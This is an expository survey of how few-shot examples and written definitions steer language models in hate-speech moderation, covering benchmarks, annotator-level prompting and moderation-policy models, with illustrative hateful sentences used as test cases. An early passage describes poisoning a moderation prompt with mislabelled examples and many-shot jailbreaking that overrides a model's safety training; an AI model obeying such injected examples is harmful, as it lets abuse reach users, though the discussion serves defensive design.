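A model that followed every demonstration would also copy the labelling mistakes in them. A moderator who labels 200 posts in an afternoon will mislabel a few, and a prior strong enough to outweigh one bad label protects the results. When a model contradicts a label with high confidence, the label may be wrong. This may explain some of the persistent "errors" in Casanova and colleagues' experiment, which counted any departure from the dataset's label as an error. A majority vote can also produce a set of labels that no single person would have given, and Chochlakis and colleagues found that models rejected such labels more often than those of individual annotators.

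Bad labels may also be deliberate. Someone who can add examples to a moderation prompt could let abuse through by labelling slurs against one group as acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues concede their models try to follow the description and examples "regardless of content", and say the method would need changes to respect a developer's restrictions.

A strong prior is an unreliable defence. Bigelow and colleagues took some of their test material from earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long run of examples overrides a model's safety training. Fewer than 128 examples were enough to switch Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from its usual answers to those of a psychopathic or narcissistic character. A determined attacker can supply that many examples more easily than an ordinary user who has 20 carefully labelled posts, so a strong prior may hinder the user more than the attacker. Controlling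 who can edit the prompt is a better safeguard.

A single demonstration that contradicts the model's prior could reflect either an honest mistake or an unusual standard. Several demonstrations help distinguish the two, because a standard recurs in every relevant example while mistakes point in different directions. In the odds calculation, one mistaken label lowers the odds from 19:1 to 9.5:1 and leaves the verdict unchanged, but five labels that consistently express the same standard flip it. A model that updated in this way would tolerate mistakes and still be steerable.

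Users can include several demonstrations of each point on which their standard is unusual. They can also run the label-in-a-haystack test on their own examples and reread the ones whose labels the model fails to copy. Chochlakis and colleagues recommend showing such a text to the annotator again before accepting the model's alternative. The annotator can then correct the label if it was a mistake. If it was intended, the model's prior on that point is strong and the prompt needs more examples.

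## Demonstrations compared with written definitions

A user can write the standard down instead of adding more examples. A written definition covers posts that no example resembles, and it can state exceptions. But it relies on words such as "demeaning", and the result depends on how broadly the model applies them. A demonstration shows the intended judgement for one text, but the model has to infer the rule behind it.

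Take a post that repeats an insult in order to condemn it:

> Someone sprayed "Poles are vermin" on our school wall. What a disgusting thing to write.

Suppose the prompt contains only a definition: "A post is hateful if it demeans people because of their nationality, religion, sex or another protected characteristic." If a post quotes demeaning graffiti in order to condemn it, the definition doesn't settle whether the quoted words or the writer's rejection of them should count, so the model relies on its prior. The user can add an exception: "A post that quotes such language in order to condemn it is not hateful." This exception covers the graffiti post, but it doesn't help with "Poles are always late", where the question is whether the remark demeans anybody.

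Now suppose the prompt has no definition, only two demonstrations. "Poles are vermin" has the label "hateful", and "My uncle says Poles are vermin, and I'm ashamed of him" has the label "not hateful". At least two rules fit both labels, and they disagree about other posts:

| New post | If condemning the insult exempts a post | If quoting the insult exempts a post |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sprayed "Poles are vermin" on our school wall. What a disgusting thing to write. | Not hateful | Not hateful |
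| My uncle says Poles are vermin, and he's right. | Hateful | Not hateful |

The model would label the graffiti post correctly under either rule, so the user might not notice that it had learned the wrong one. Adding the second post as a demonstration labelled "hateful" rules out the quoting rule.

A few demonstrations are consistent with many different rules. Suppose only three yes-or-no features matter: whether a post contains an insult to a group, whether it quotes somebody, and whether it condemns what it mentions. These features give 2³ = 8 kinds of post, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for assigning one of two labels to each kind. Each demonstration of a new kind halves that number, so two leave 64 rules and three leave 32. A few examples can still work because the model's prior makes most of the remaining rules implausible. A written definition that includes its exception specifies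 a single rule, provided that the model interprets the words as the user meant them.

When a prompt includes both a definition and demonstrations, the definition identifies condemnation as the feature that matters, and the demonstrations show what condemnation looks like. The demonstrations can also establish how broadly "demeaning" applies, by including "Poles are always late" with whichever label the user prefers. In Casanova and colleagues' tests, however, average accuracy was slightly lower with both (81.6%) than with a definition alone (82.0%).

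### Definitions and demonstrations on HateCheck

HateCheck, a benchmark of 3,728 short English texts built from templates, includes many posts like the one about graffiti. It covers 29 situations, 11 of which look hateful but are not, such as denials ("I don't hate immigrants") and reclaimed slurs. In *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bateni (2026) tested three small models on HateCheck: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

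The prompts contained no definition, the definition by HateCheck's creators, or a structured version. The structured version spelled out which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups such as men count, whether the speaker's identity matters, what kind of negative reference is required and what consequences the text might incite. Bateni combined each of these with no demonstrations or with eight, four per label, that were random, varied or similar to the text. These are the macro-F1 scores, in per cent, without a definition and with the creators' definition:

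| Demonstrations | Gemma, none | Gemma, definition | Qwen, none | Qwen, definition | Llama, none | Llama, definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
| Random | 77.8 | 78.5 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| Varied | 80.9 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 82.0 |
| Similar | 87.7 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

The definition clearly helped only Gemma, and only without demonstrations. In all other cases it made little difference or lowered the score, and the structured version did slightly worse on average. Gemma also scored higher with the definition alone (82.5) than with the definition and random demonstrations (78.5), so adding examples to a definition can lower the score. Bateni suggests that the smallest model performs poorly with longer prompts.

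Every model scored best with demonstrations similar to the text being judged, but HateCheck scores overstate how well this method works. Bateni retrieved the demonstrations from the test set itself, excluding only the text being judged, and texts from the same template are nearly identical. For "I hate women", the closest examples are "I despise women", labelled hateful, and "Let me be clear: I don't hate women", labelled not hateful. A moderator will rarely have such close labelled examples for a new post. On real German tweets, Gnadt and colleagues found much smaller and less consistent gains from retrieval over random selection.

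Averaged over all 36 combinations of model, definition and demonstrations, the models wrongly flagged 32.4% of the harmless texts and missed only 4.1% of the hateful ones. Among the harmless texts, average accuracy was 38.5% on denunciations that quote hate, like the graffiti post, and 22.8% on abuse of individuals for reasons unrelated to any protected group.

The models mostly misclassified abuse of individuals even when their prompts included a written definition. A definition ought to help most with these texts, since it gives the boundary HateCheck uses, which counts abuse as hateful only when it targets people as members of a protected group. Of the 36 combinations, 24 included a definition. Average accuracy on these texts was 22.8% across all 36, so even if the 12 without a definition got every text wrong, the 24 with one would average only 34% (22.8 × 36 / 24). By the same calculation,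 accuracy with a definition was at most 58% on denunciations that quote hate.

Each combination ran only once, and results from models of 2 to 3 billion parameters don't reliably predict how larger ones behave. But Bateni points to earlier zero-shot tests by Melis and colleagues, in which Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B also did best on HateCheck without a definition. Llama-3's training data may have included the benchmark, which would have made a definition less useful.

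### A platform's policy compared with its past decisions

Newer and larger models make better use of written rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared rules with examples on posts from the social network Bluesky, using models that included Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and the open 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The written policy, about 3,000 words long, described each label, explained the principles behind the rules and listed detailed violations and exceptions. The example-based prompt used Bluesky's past decisions, with ten posts for each label and ten safe posts.

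On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the full policy and the best set of examples, those most typical of each label, gave similar F1 scores for unsafe content:

| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
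| | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Examples and detailed rules produced similar F1 scores but different errors. With examples, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 caught more unsafe posts but also flagged more harmless ones. Adding detailed rules to the bare label descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Rules can state what is allowed, which may be hard to infer from examples that are mostly violations.

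The mix of examples may partly explain this. Bluesky's moderation service mainly uses nine labels, so the prompt would have held about ninety violations and only ten safe posts. Majority label bias alone could then make a model flag more posts. The same imbalance may explain why retrieved examples did worst in this experiment, since a harmless post would have appeared alongside the violations that most resembled it.

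The examples were also at a disadvantage because Majumdar and colleagues scored the models against their own labels, and they had judged only 83.7% of a sample of posts moderated by Bluesky to be unsafe. If the same was true of the examples, about one "violation" in six contradicted the labels used for scoring. The policy didn't match those labels perfectly either, because its detailed rules came from the documentation of a commercial moderation service.

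The experiment is only indirect evidence about social judgement, because most of the nine labels concern sexual or graphic content and only "rude", "intolerance" and "threat" concern how people treat each other. About 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were unsafe, so even the rise in Gemma 4's recall from 0.67 to 0.92 represents only six or seven posts.

Gemma 4 was about 6.5 times slower with examples than with the policy. Labelling the full benchmark with examples cost 2.7 times as much as with the policy for Gemini 3.5, and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6. Many of the examples contained images, so a prompt with a few short text examples would cost much less.

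Written rules also outperformed examples in a text-only comparison. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes DPR, a system that researches and drafts a full policy from a short description of a category. On OpenAI's moderation data, prompts with these policies reached an average F1 of 0.792 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.831 with Qwen2.5 7B. They beat both the short description alone and human-written examples in all five categories, including hate. The gains were largest for violence, harassment and self-harm, where a brief definition leaves many cases undecided.

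### People building their own filters

These experiments start from a finished policy or a stock of labelled posts. An ordinary user has neither, and may not know exactly what their standard is. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments on gun control. Each first labelled 100 comments "keep" or "remove", which served as the test of their own filters. They then built a filter in each of three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

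- labelling further comments, chosen by a program that looked for the ones it was least sure about;
- writing keyword rules, with exceptions;
- describing unwanted comments in a prompt for GPT-4, with optional examples.

The labelling method used the labels to train a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model, rather than giving them to a language model as few-shot demonstrations. The prompting method encouraged people to include examples. The study therefore compares three ways of expressing a preference and does not compare definitions with demonstrations.

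The published results are average differences between the finished filters:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting minus labelling | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.205 | +0.141 |
| Prompting minus rules | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.232 | +0.105 |
| Rules minus labelling | −0.004 | +0.097 | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompting had the best F1 because of its higher recall. Its precision did not differ statistically significantly from that of the other methods, and all three had practically the same accuracy. Participants wanted to remove 35 of the 100 test comments on average, so 0.205 more recall means about 7 more unwanted comments removed. Since accuracy did not rise, the prompts must also have removed roughly 7 more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on the person. One participant worried about living in an echo chamber,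 while another said that losing a few harmless posts hardly mattered.

On average, the prompts reached 95% of their peak F1 within 5 minutes and 95% of their peak recall within 7. Precision hardly improved after the first two minutes, partly because participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comment instead of refining the ones they had. Refining them was hard because GPT-4 applied their descriptions too broadly. One participant could not get it to separate mild insults from serious attacks, and another could not get it to separate threats from comments that merely used the word "shoot" or "kill".

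At this point some participants switched from descriptions to demonstrations, pasting misclassified comments into their prompts. Four used more than five demonstrations. One participant liked being able to convey ideas "that specific words do not allude to". Another was frustrated that GPT-4 still kept a comment they had pasted in as an example of what to remove. The label-in-a-haystack test produced similar failures.

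The interviews suggest that participants found writing prompts easiest when they had a clear, general preference, labelling easiest when they could recognise an unwanted comment but not say what was wrong with it, and keywords easiest when they wanted to avoid one particular topic. There was no significant overall favourite. Wang and colleagues propose combining the methods, such as by having a language model suggest a written preference based on a few labelled comments. Most participants were undergraduates. GPT-4 is also now old, so newer models may draw finer distinctions from the same descriptions.

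### Examples inside a moderation policy

Some developers now train models to read a policy and apply it. OpenAI released two such open models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. Developers who use these models supply the policy with each request and can change it without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts this with ordinary classifiers, which infer the boundary from many labelled examples.

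Even so, the recommended policies contain examples. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, an online guide to the models, divides a policy into an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and examples. It recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with four to six short examples near the boundary, some violating the policy and some not. The instructions for OpenAI's ready-made teen safety policies of 2026 similarly tell the model to use a policy's labels and examples as its framework for deciding. Those first policies cover topics such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges, but not hate speech.

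Examples can also be used to correct an existing policy. Gajcin's *Customising safety policies of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes work at IBM on a tool that helps people update a policy by adding conditions, definitions or examples. Wang and colleagues' participants did something similar by hand when they pasted in misclassified comments.

OpenAI has published accuracy figures for its gpt-oss-safeguard models but no comparison of policies with and without examples. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model, when applying several policies at once, got all of them right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Training on policies evidently helped. But OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can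 do better, so large numbers of examples contain information that its written policies lack.

Special training also doesn't guarantee that a model will apply a new policy well. Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral, a safety model designed to accept different policies. Given Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of the random posts, while the general-purpose Mistral model it came from flagged 10%.

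*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) is the closest test of adding examples to a policy. It used Jev and Laya, two models that read a text and instructions but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. In one task, the models decided which of 41 categories in Facebook's hate speech policy a sentence violated, if any. They saw either the written rules alone or the rules with the five most similar cases from a labelled collection. Both prompts offered the same list of possible answers, because a shorter list drawn from the retrieved cases would have made the task easier.

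Jev generally chose the right rule more often when given the past cases. Laya was less consistent, and the cases often changed how many violations it reported without making it better at recognising them. Mazzoni and Failla's results support the advice for one of their two models. But they retrieved new cases for every text, whereas the guide recommends a handful of fixed examples at the boundary. Nobody appears to have published a test of that approach.

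### When examples help a definition and when they undermine it

Examples add most when a definition depends on a matter of degree. A writer cannot specify exactly how contemptuous a joke must be before it "demeans" a group, but a labelled joke on each side of the line narrows the range. Two examples that differ in only one respect are especially informative. "My uncle says Poles are vermin, and I'm ashamed of him" and the same sentence ending "and he's right" differ only in the speaker's attitude, so little else could explain why their labels differ.

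If the user can state the exception in a sentence, doing so is usually better than demonstrating it. The sentence applies to every group and phrasing, while examples about Poles don't show whether the same rule holds for Muslims or women. Given the HateCheck results, it is worth testing whether the model follows the sentence, and adding demonstrations of the exception if it doesn't.

Examples can unintentionally narrow a definition. If every "hateful" example calls a nationality vermin, a model may label only crude insults about nationality as hateful, even though the definition mentions religion and sex. Including several groups and both mild and crude wording under each label reduces this risk. Too many examples with one label can also shift the threshold, as may have happened with the Bluesky posts. Balancing the labels makes this less likely.

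A direct contradiction between the definition and the examples is worse, because the user cannot tell which the model will follow. This can happen when the examples are past decisions made under older rules or come from a dataset with a different definition. It also happens when a person's written definition does not match their own judgements. For example, someone may write that only attacks on a group count as hateful and then label "Women are naturally good with children" as hateful.

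Users can look for such conflicts before combining the two by giving the model only the definition, having it judge the candidate examples, and reading every case where its verdict differs from the label. Sometimes the label is wrong, and sometimes it is right but the definition lacks an exception, which the user can then add. If the definition already covers the case and the model has misapplied it, the example belongs in the prompt. Examples the model already judges correctly from the definition are less likely to change anything, though a few may stop it from treating every borderline post as a violation.

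## Using particular people's past labels as demonstrations

The labels in a prompt can all come from one person. For example, a model can be given 20 posts along with one moderator's judgement of each, then asked to predict how that moderator would judge a 21st.

The same method can represent a group whose members disagree. The user prompts the model once for each annotator, with that annotator's labels, and averages the answers. If the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.9 for one annotator, 0.7 for a second and 0.2 for a third, the predicted soft label is 60% hateful. Using majority labels in the prompt would steer the model towards "hateful" and leave out the third annotator's view.

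### Past labels compared with descriptions of people

A user could describe the person instead of showing their past labels. One prompt in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) gives the model a definition of hate speech and an annotator's background, then asks how that annotator is likely to label a text. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) has separate prompts for predicting from people's backgrounds, from their "historical labeling of hate speech", and from both.

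At best, a description gives the model the view of a typical group member. But members of a group disagree, as the three Muslim annotators of HS-Brexit did on many tweets.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual annotators' ratings in five tasks, including the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions somewhat. Adding an arbitrary ID number improved them much more, and once the model had the ID, the demographic details made no substantial difference. These details mainly helped with annotators whose combination of attributes was unique, so the model was probably using the details as another ID. Neither the details nor the ID helped predict the ratings of annotators who were not in the training data.

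A prompt can include any annotator's labels, even a new annotator's, whereas an annotator ID only works if the model has already trained on that person's labels.

A language model can also turn a person's labelled examples into a written profile of their values, which is then used to make predictions. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), these profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in the examples and contained more of it than demographic details did. A profile is also easier to check than a list of 30 labels.

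*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested personas on reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies during training. The tests, run mostly in 2024, used open models and no past labels. Each prompt assigned a persona through a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question with the group's answer filled in. Elle then compared the replies the model favoured with the group's real answers to opinion surveys.

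Elle reports almost no statistically significant effects, although an overall test of each prompt style did find a significant difference from using no persona. The effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15, and most models matched the target groups better without the persona. On a test of stereotypes, personas made two models more likely to reward the stereotyped answer and one less likely. These were reward models rather than classifiers, so the results are only a warning that naming a group may not move a model towards the group's views.

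### How majority voting can make demonstrations inconsistent

Suppose three annotators decide whether sentences are stereotypes. Ada counts only claims about what people are like by nature. Ben counts every generalisation about a group. Chloe counts only unflattering ones.

| Sentence | Ada | Ben | Chloe | Majority | Winning pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women are naturally good with children. | yes | yes | no | yes | Ada and Ben |
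| Germans are always punctual. | no | yes | no | no | Ada and Chloe |
| Students never clean up after themselves. | no | yes | yes | yes | Ben and Chloe |

Each annotator follows a simple rule, but the majority's labels match no single annotator's. A model shown the majority's labels would see one flattering generalisation marked "yes" and another marked "no". These labels all fit the rule that a stereotype is a generalisation that is either unflattering or about nature, but no annotator holds that rule, and a model is unlikely to infer it from so few examples.

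The problem is worse when different people label different texts, as in most large datasets. If someone who shares Ben's view replaces Chloe for the sentence "The Swiss are always punctual", the majority label becomes "yes", although it was "no" for the sentence about the Germans. No sensible rule about the content of the sentences would produce both labels.

A model might reasonably treat such labels as noise and rely on its prior. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, tested whether this explains why demonstrations had so little effect in their earlier work on emotions. They identified small groups of annotators who had labelled the same texts, then built prompts with the same 45 demonstrations in the same order. Only the labels differed, and these came from either one annotator or the majority.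 The choice and order of texts therefore can't explain any difference in the results.

They used six models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. In one dataset, six annotators labelled emotions, and in the other, five labelled the moral concerns in Reddit comments, such as care, loyalty and authority. Judging whether a comment expresses anger or appeals to authority is similar to judging whether it is hateful, since reasonable people disagree about both. But the annotators weren't asked to judge a social group in either dataset, and models may have stronger priors about hate speech.

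Chochlakis and colleagues found that the models usually predicted individual annotators' labels better than the majority's. They ranked the majority's labels alongside each annotator's by how well the models predicted them, and the majority's fell in the lower half in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On the moral data, the majority's labels ranked last for three of the six models.

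This is partly because the majority started further from the models' priors. Annotators who started far from the priors tended to gain most from having their labels in the prompt, though some of that gain may be a statistical artefact. With only 71 or 100 test texts, anyone whose starting score is too low by chance will appear to improve more. The majority also started low but gained less than the typical annotator, which is the best evidence in the study that something about majority labels makes them hard to learn from.

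Predictions also tended to be better for people who often disagreed with the majority, but this result is weaker. Of 24 correlations, 17 pointed this way, but only six of those were significant, and each correlation covers five or six people.

Chochlakis and colleagues describe one annotator who habitually marked a comment "authority" if it merely mentioned an authority figure. When the prompt included this person's labels, all six models got better at predicting the "authority" label. GPT-4o mini's F1 rose from 0.23 to 0.40 and Llama-3-8B's from 0.12 to 0.28. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may be because this annotator used the label more often than the others did.

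However, aggregation does not explain the whole problem, because a much smaller network trained on the majority's labels still predicted them far better than any of the language models did, as in the earlier work on emotions.

### Opt-ICL at the 2025 shared task

The largest comparison of methods for predicting individual annotators' labels is a competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025). Its two tasks were to predict each annotator's label and the soft label for each text. The four datasets covered irony in nine languages, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one statement follows from another. None was about hate speech or stereotypes, whereas most of the 2023 edition's datasets were.

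Opt-ICL, which Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, won both tasks overall. Each prompt began with a description of the task and the annotator's demographic details. It then gave as many of that person's past labels as would fit into 3,000 tokens, about 16 for irony and 29 to 35 for the other datasets, along with any explanations the annotator had written. It ended with the new text.

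The model was the base version of Gemma-3-12B, with two further steps of training:

1. Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many datasets to adapt to the examples in its prompt.
2. Fine-tuning on the competition dataset itself, with every training prompt containing the labels of just one person.

The second step treats each annotator as a separate task. It trains the model to infer a person's labelling habits from some of their labels and use those habits to predict the rest. Sorensen and Choi combined the predictions for each text's annotators to produce soft labels.

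They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The scores below are errors in predicting individual labels, so lower is better. The irony and inference scores are error rates, and the sarcasm and paraphrase scores are the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the rating scale.

| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
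| Always the most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Only one of the person's labels | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No demographic details | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Neither step of training | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |

Cutting the person's past labels in the prompt to one made the predictions worse on every dataset. Of the eight comparisons, which include the soft-label task, seven showed a statistically significant decline. Sorensen and Choi did not test a prompt with no past labels, which might have done even worse. Removing the demographic details made a small difference for irony and none elsewhere.

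The extra examples probably helped by showing how the person labels, not just by illustrating the task, because the model had already trained on thousands of labels from the larger datasets and should have learned the task well. A prompt with 30 labels from other annotators would have tested this directly. The paraphrase prompts also included each annotator's ID, and the model had seen those annotators' labels in training, but its error still rose from 0.119 to 0.216 when the prompt left out the annotator's labels.

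The gain was small on irony, where the winning system made only 27 fewer errors per 1,000 labels than a program that always gave the most frequent answer. Without the two steps of training, Gemma did worse than that program, even with the person's past labels in its prompt. On the sarcasm data, the untrained model already did much better than the program. Past labels alone may therefore be enough for some judgements but not others, and it would be unsafe to assume that they are enough for hate speech.

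Commercial models can do fairly well without further training. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second overall by giving GPT-4o ten of each annotator's past labels. Their error was 0.300 for irony and 0.172 for sarcasm. On irony, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B did worse than always predicting the most frequent label, which Ignatev and colleagues attribute to the models' weak support for some of the nine languages.

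GPT-4o and the other models reproduced some annotators' specific habits. One annotator in the paraphrase dataset often scored unrelated questions 0, where the others would give a negative score. The models tended to do the same for this person, and never predicted a 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. But they also predicted that everyone would agree on some texts that seemed straightforward but had divided the annotators. In one such exchange, somebody recalls when a person could live on a few small coins, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found the reply ironic.

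All the annotators in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. The results therefore show how well Opt-ICL predicts those annotators' labels on new texts, but not how well it would predict a new annotator's labels.

### Demonstrations that show a divided vote

A user can show the annotators' disagreement in the demonstrations instead of prompting the model once per person. In *Seeing All Sides*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026) tried three label formats: the majority's answer ("yes"), the individual votes ([0, 0, 1, 1, 0]), and the proportions ([0.7, 0.3]). They compared the model's answers with the annotators' actual split. When the format did not give proportions directly, they used the model's probabilities for the label words.

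Accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose. Suppose that 60% of annotators call a post hateful and the model gives "hateful" a probability of 95%. The two have the same majority, so accuracy counts the verdict as right, but the model has missed nearly all of the disagreement. Muscato and colleagues mainly used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. For human proportions *p*, model probabilities *q* and their averages *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ) / 2, it is

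JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ).

In the example, the averages are 0.775 for "hateful" and 0.225 for "not hateful". The calculation has two halves:

- people against the average: 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.775) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.225) = 0.110
- model against the average: 0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.775) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.225) = 0.171

The divergence is the mean of the two, about 0.14 bits. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the model is certain of the opposite of a unanimous vote.

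The models were Olmo-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and DeepSeek-7B, all in versions tuned to follow instructions. Few-shot prompts held one demonstration per class, so two in all. Most of the comparisons also included an instruction to consider several perspectives, which for HS-Brexit mentioned Muslim immigrants and people from other backgrounds. These are the lowest divergences for each dataset across all the models and prompts:

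| Dataset | Judgement | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Best few-shot format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | Hate speech, English | 0.19 | 0.18 | Majority |
| MD | Offensive language, English | 0.14 | 0.18 | Majority |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse in chatbot conversations, English | 0.18 | 0.15 | Majority |
| ArMIS | Sexism, Arabic | 0.25 | 0.13 | Proportions |
| MultiPICo | Irony, Italian | 0.13 | 0.13 | Individual votes |

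Muscato and colleagues conclude that prompting for several perspectives brings models closer to the range of human judgements. But their preprint from the previous year, *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested the same four models on the three English datasets and found that few-shot prompts often missed the full spread of opinion. The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions do. In both, the models did best on the English data with majority labels, and demonstrations that showed a divided vote did better only on the Arabic and Italian data added in 2026.

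The one large gain from demonstrations, on Arabic sexism, is also less impressive than it looks. Three people labelled each tweet, and they all agreed on 65% of them. From these figures, a program that always answered 50/50 would have an average divergence of 0.21 bits, or 0.15 with natural logarithms. The best model's 0.13 is not much better if Muscato and colleagues used natural logarithms. Its cross-entropy, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, was 0.73, slightly worse than the 0.69 the 50/50 program would score. The label it rated more likely was right only 51% of the time. The demonstrations may simply have moved its answers closer to 50/50 on every tweet.

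HS-Brexit has a similar problem. The best zero-shot set-up was 89.29% accurate, which is exactly what a program would score by calling all 168 test tweets "not hateful", since 150 of them have that label. This could be a coincidence, but a comparison with a program that ignores the text would have been useful for all five datasets.

Two demonstrations can show a model little about where people disagree. From one text with a three-to-two vote, it can learn that disagreement is possible, but little about which other texts would cause it. The past labels in an Opt-ICL prompt contain far more information about each person, so the results for small models with two examples are weak evidence against the general approach.

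### When the model cannot predict somebody

Some annotators are careless, and their past labels would make bad demonstrations. They are usually identified by how often they disagree with everyone else, but this also catches honest people with unusual views. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) propose checking whether each person's labels are consistent with one another instead. They give Mistral-7B ten of a person's labels, chosen at random, and have it predict the rest. If the F1 score falls below a threshold, they treat the person as inconsistent and remove all of that person's labels.

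They tested this on two collections of comments that Democrats, Republicans and independents had rated for offensiveness. At a threshold of 0.45, the method kept about 70% of annotators in one collection and 55% in the other. Mistral-7B then predicted each political group's majority labels, using 15 demonstrations from the remaining annotators. Its F1 for Democrats in the larger collection was 0.696, against 0.669 after filtering with CrowdTruth, an established method based on agreement between annotators. In the smaller collection the figures were 0.616 and 0.449, and the results for the other two groups were similar.

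People can label consistently and still be hard for Mistral-7B to predict. Their standard may be too subtle to infer from ten examples, or it may contradict the model's prior. Removing them would make the dataset look cleaner by deleting the views the model predicts worst. The evaluation cannot detect this, because the same model selected the people to remove and made the final predictions. Its scores would tend to rise whether those people were careless or just had standards that contradicted its prior.

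One published example of inconsistency may reflect a consistent view. An annotator saw two comments that both opposed government control of abortion, and marked only the first as offensive. But the first also called the "rioting and stuff" ridiculous, while the second insulted religious conservatives. Someone who sympathised with the protesters could easily find the first offensive and the second fair. In other examples the labels are harder to defend. One annotator marked "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive and a lewd joke as harmless.

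Dutta and colleagues reply in part that their method keeps unusual views as long as they are self-consistent, which filtering by agreement does not. They also repeated the test with Llama-3-8B and, on the smaller collection, GPT-3.5. When each model flagged the half of the annotators it predicted worst, any two models agreed on at least three quarters of the people they flagged, compared with half expected by chance. Random error by one model is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models could still share a bias. Democrats were generally the most likely to be kept by the filter. They may have labelled more carefully, or their views may have been more familiar to the model.

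The paper concedes most of the objection in its list of limitations. It mentions bias in the models, the lack of a robust way to separate justified disagreement from real inconsistency, and less reliable scores for people with few labels. The last is a serious concern in the larger collection, where each person in the sample had labelled sets of 20 comments. After ten went into the prompt, there could be as few as ten others left for judging that person's reliability.

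Chochlakis and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because the annotators their models predicted best were often those who disagreed with the majority. At least for emotions and moral concerns, holding a minority view evidently doesn't necessarily make someone hard for a model to predict. A more direct way to check annotators' consistency is to show them some of the same comments again a few weeks later. Those who give the same answers both times are consistent, even if the model predicts them badly.

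## What happens on cases the demonstrations do not cover

Suppose a moderator builds a prompt from posts collected during one news story. All the hateful demonstrations insult Muslims, and all the harmless ones are about football or the weather. The labels are equally consistent with the rule the moderator has in mind, that a post is hateful if it insults a group, and with the rule that a post is hateful if it mentions Muslims.

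The demonstrations include no harmless posts about Muslims and no insults to anybody else. A rule can give either label to each of these missing kinds of post, so four rules fit the prompt. Two test sentences tell them apart:

| A post is hateful if it … | "My Muslim neighbours are holding a street party." | "Poles are vermin." |
|---|---|---|
| insults a group | Not hateful | Hateful |
| mentions Muslims | Hateful | Not hateful |
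| insults a group and mentions Muslims | Not hateful | Not hateful |
| insults a group or mentions Muslims | Hateful | Hateful |

Adding the street party to the prompt as "not hateful" eliminates both rules under which any mention of Muslims is hateful. Also adding the sentence about Poles as "hateful" eliminates the rule under which only insults to Muslims are hateful, leaving only the intended rule.

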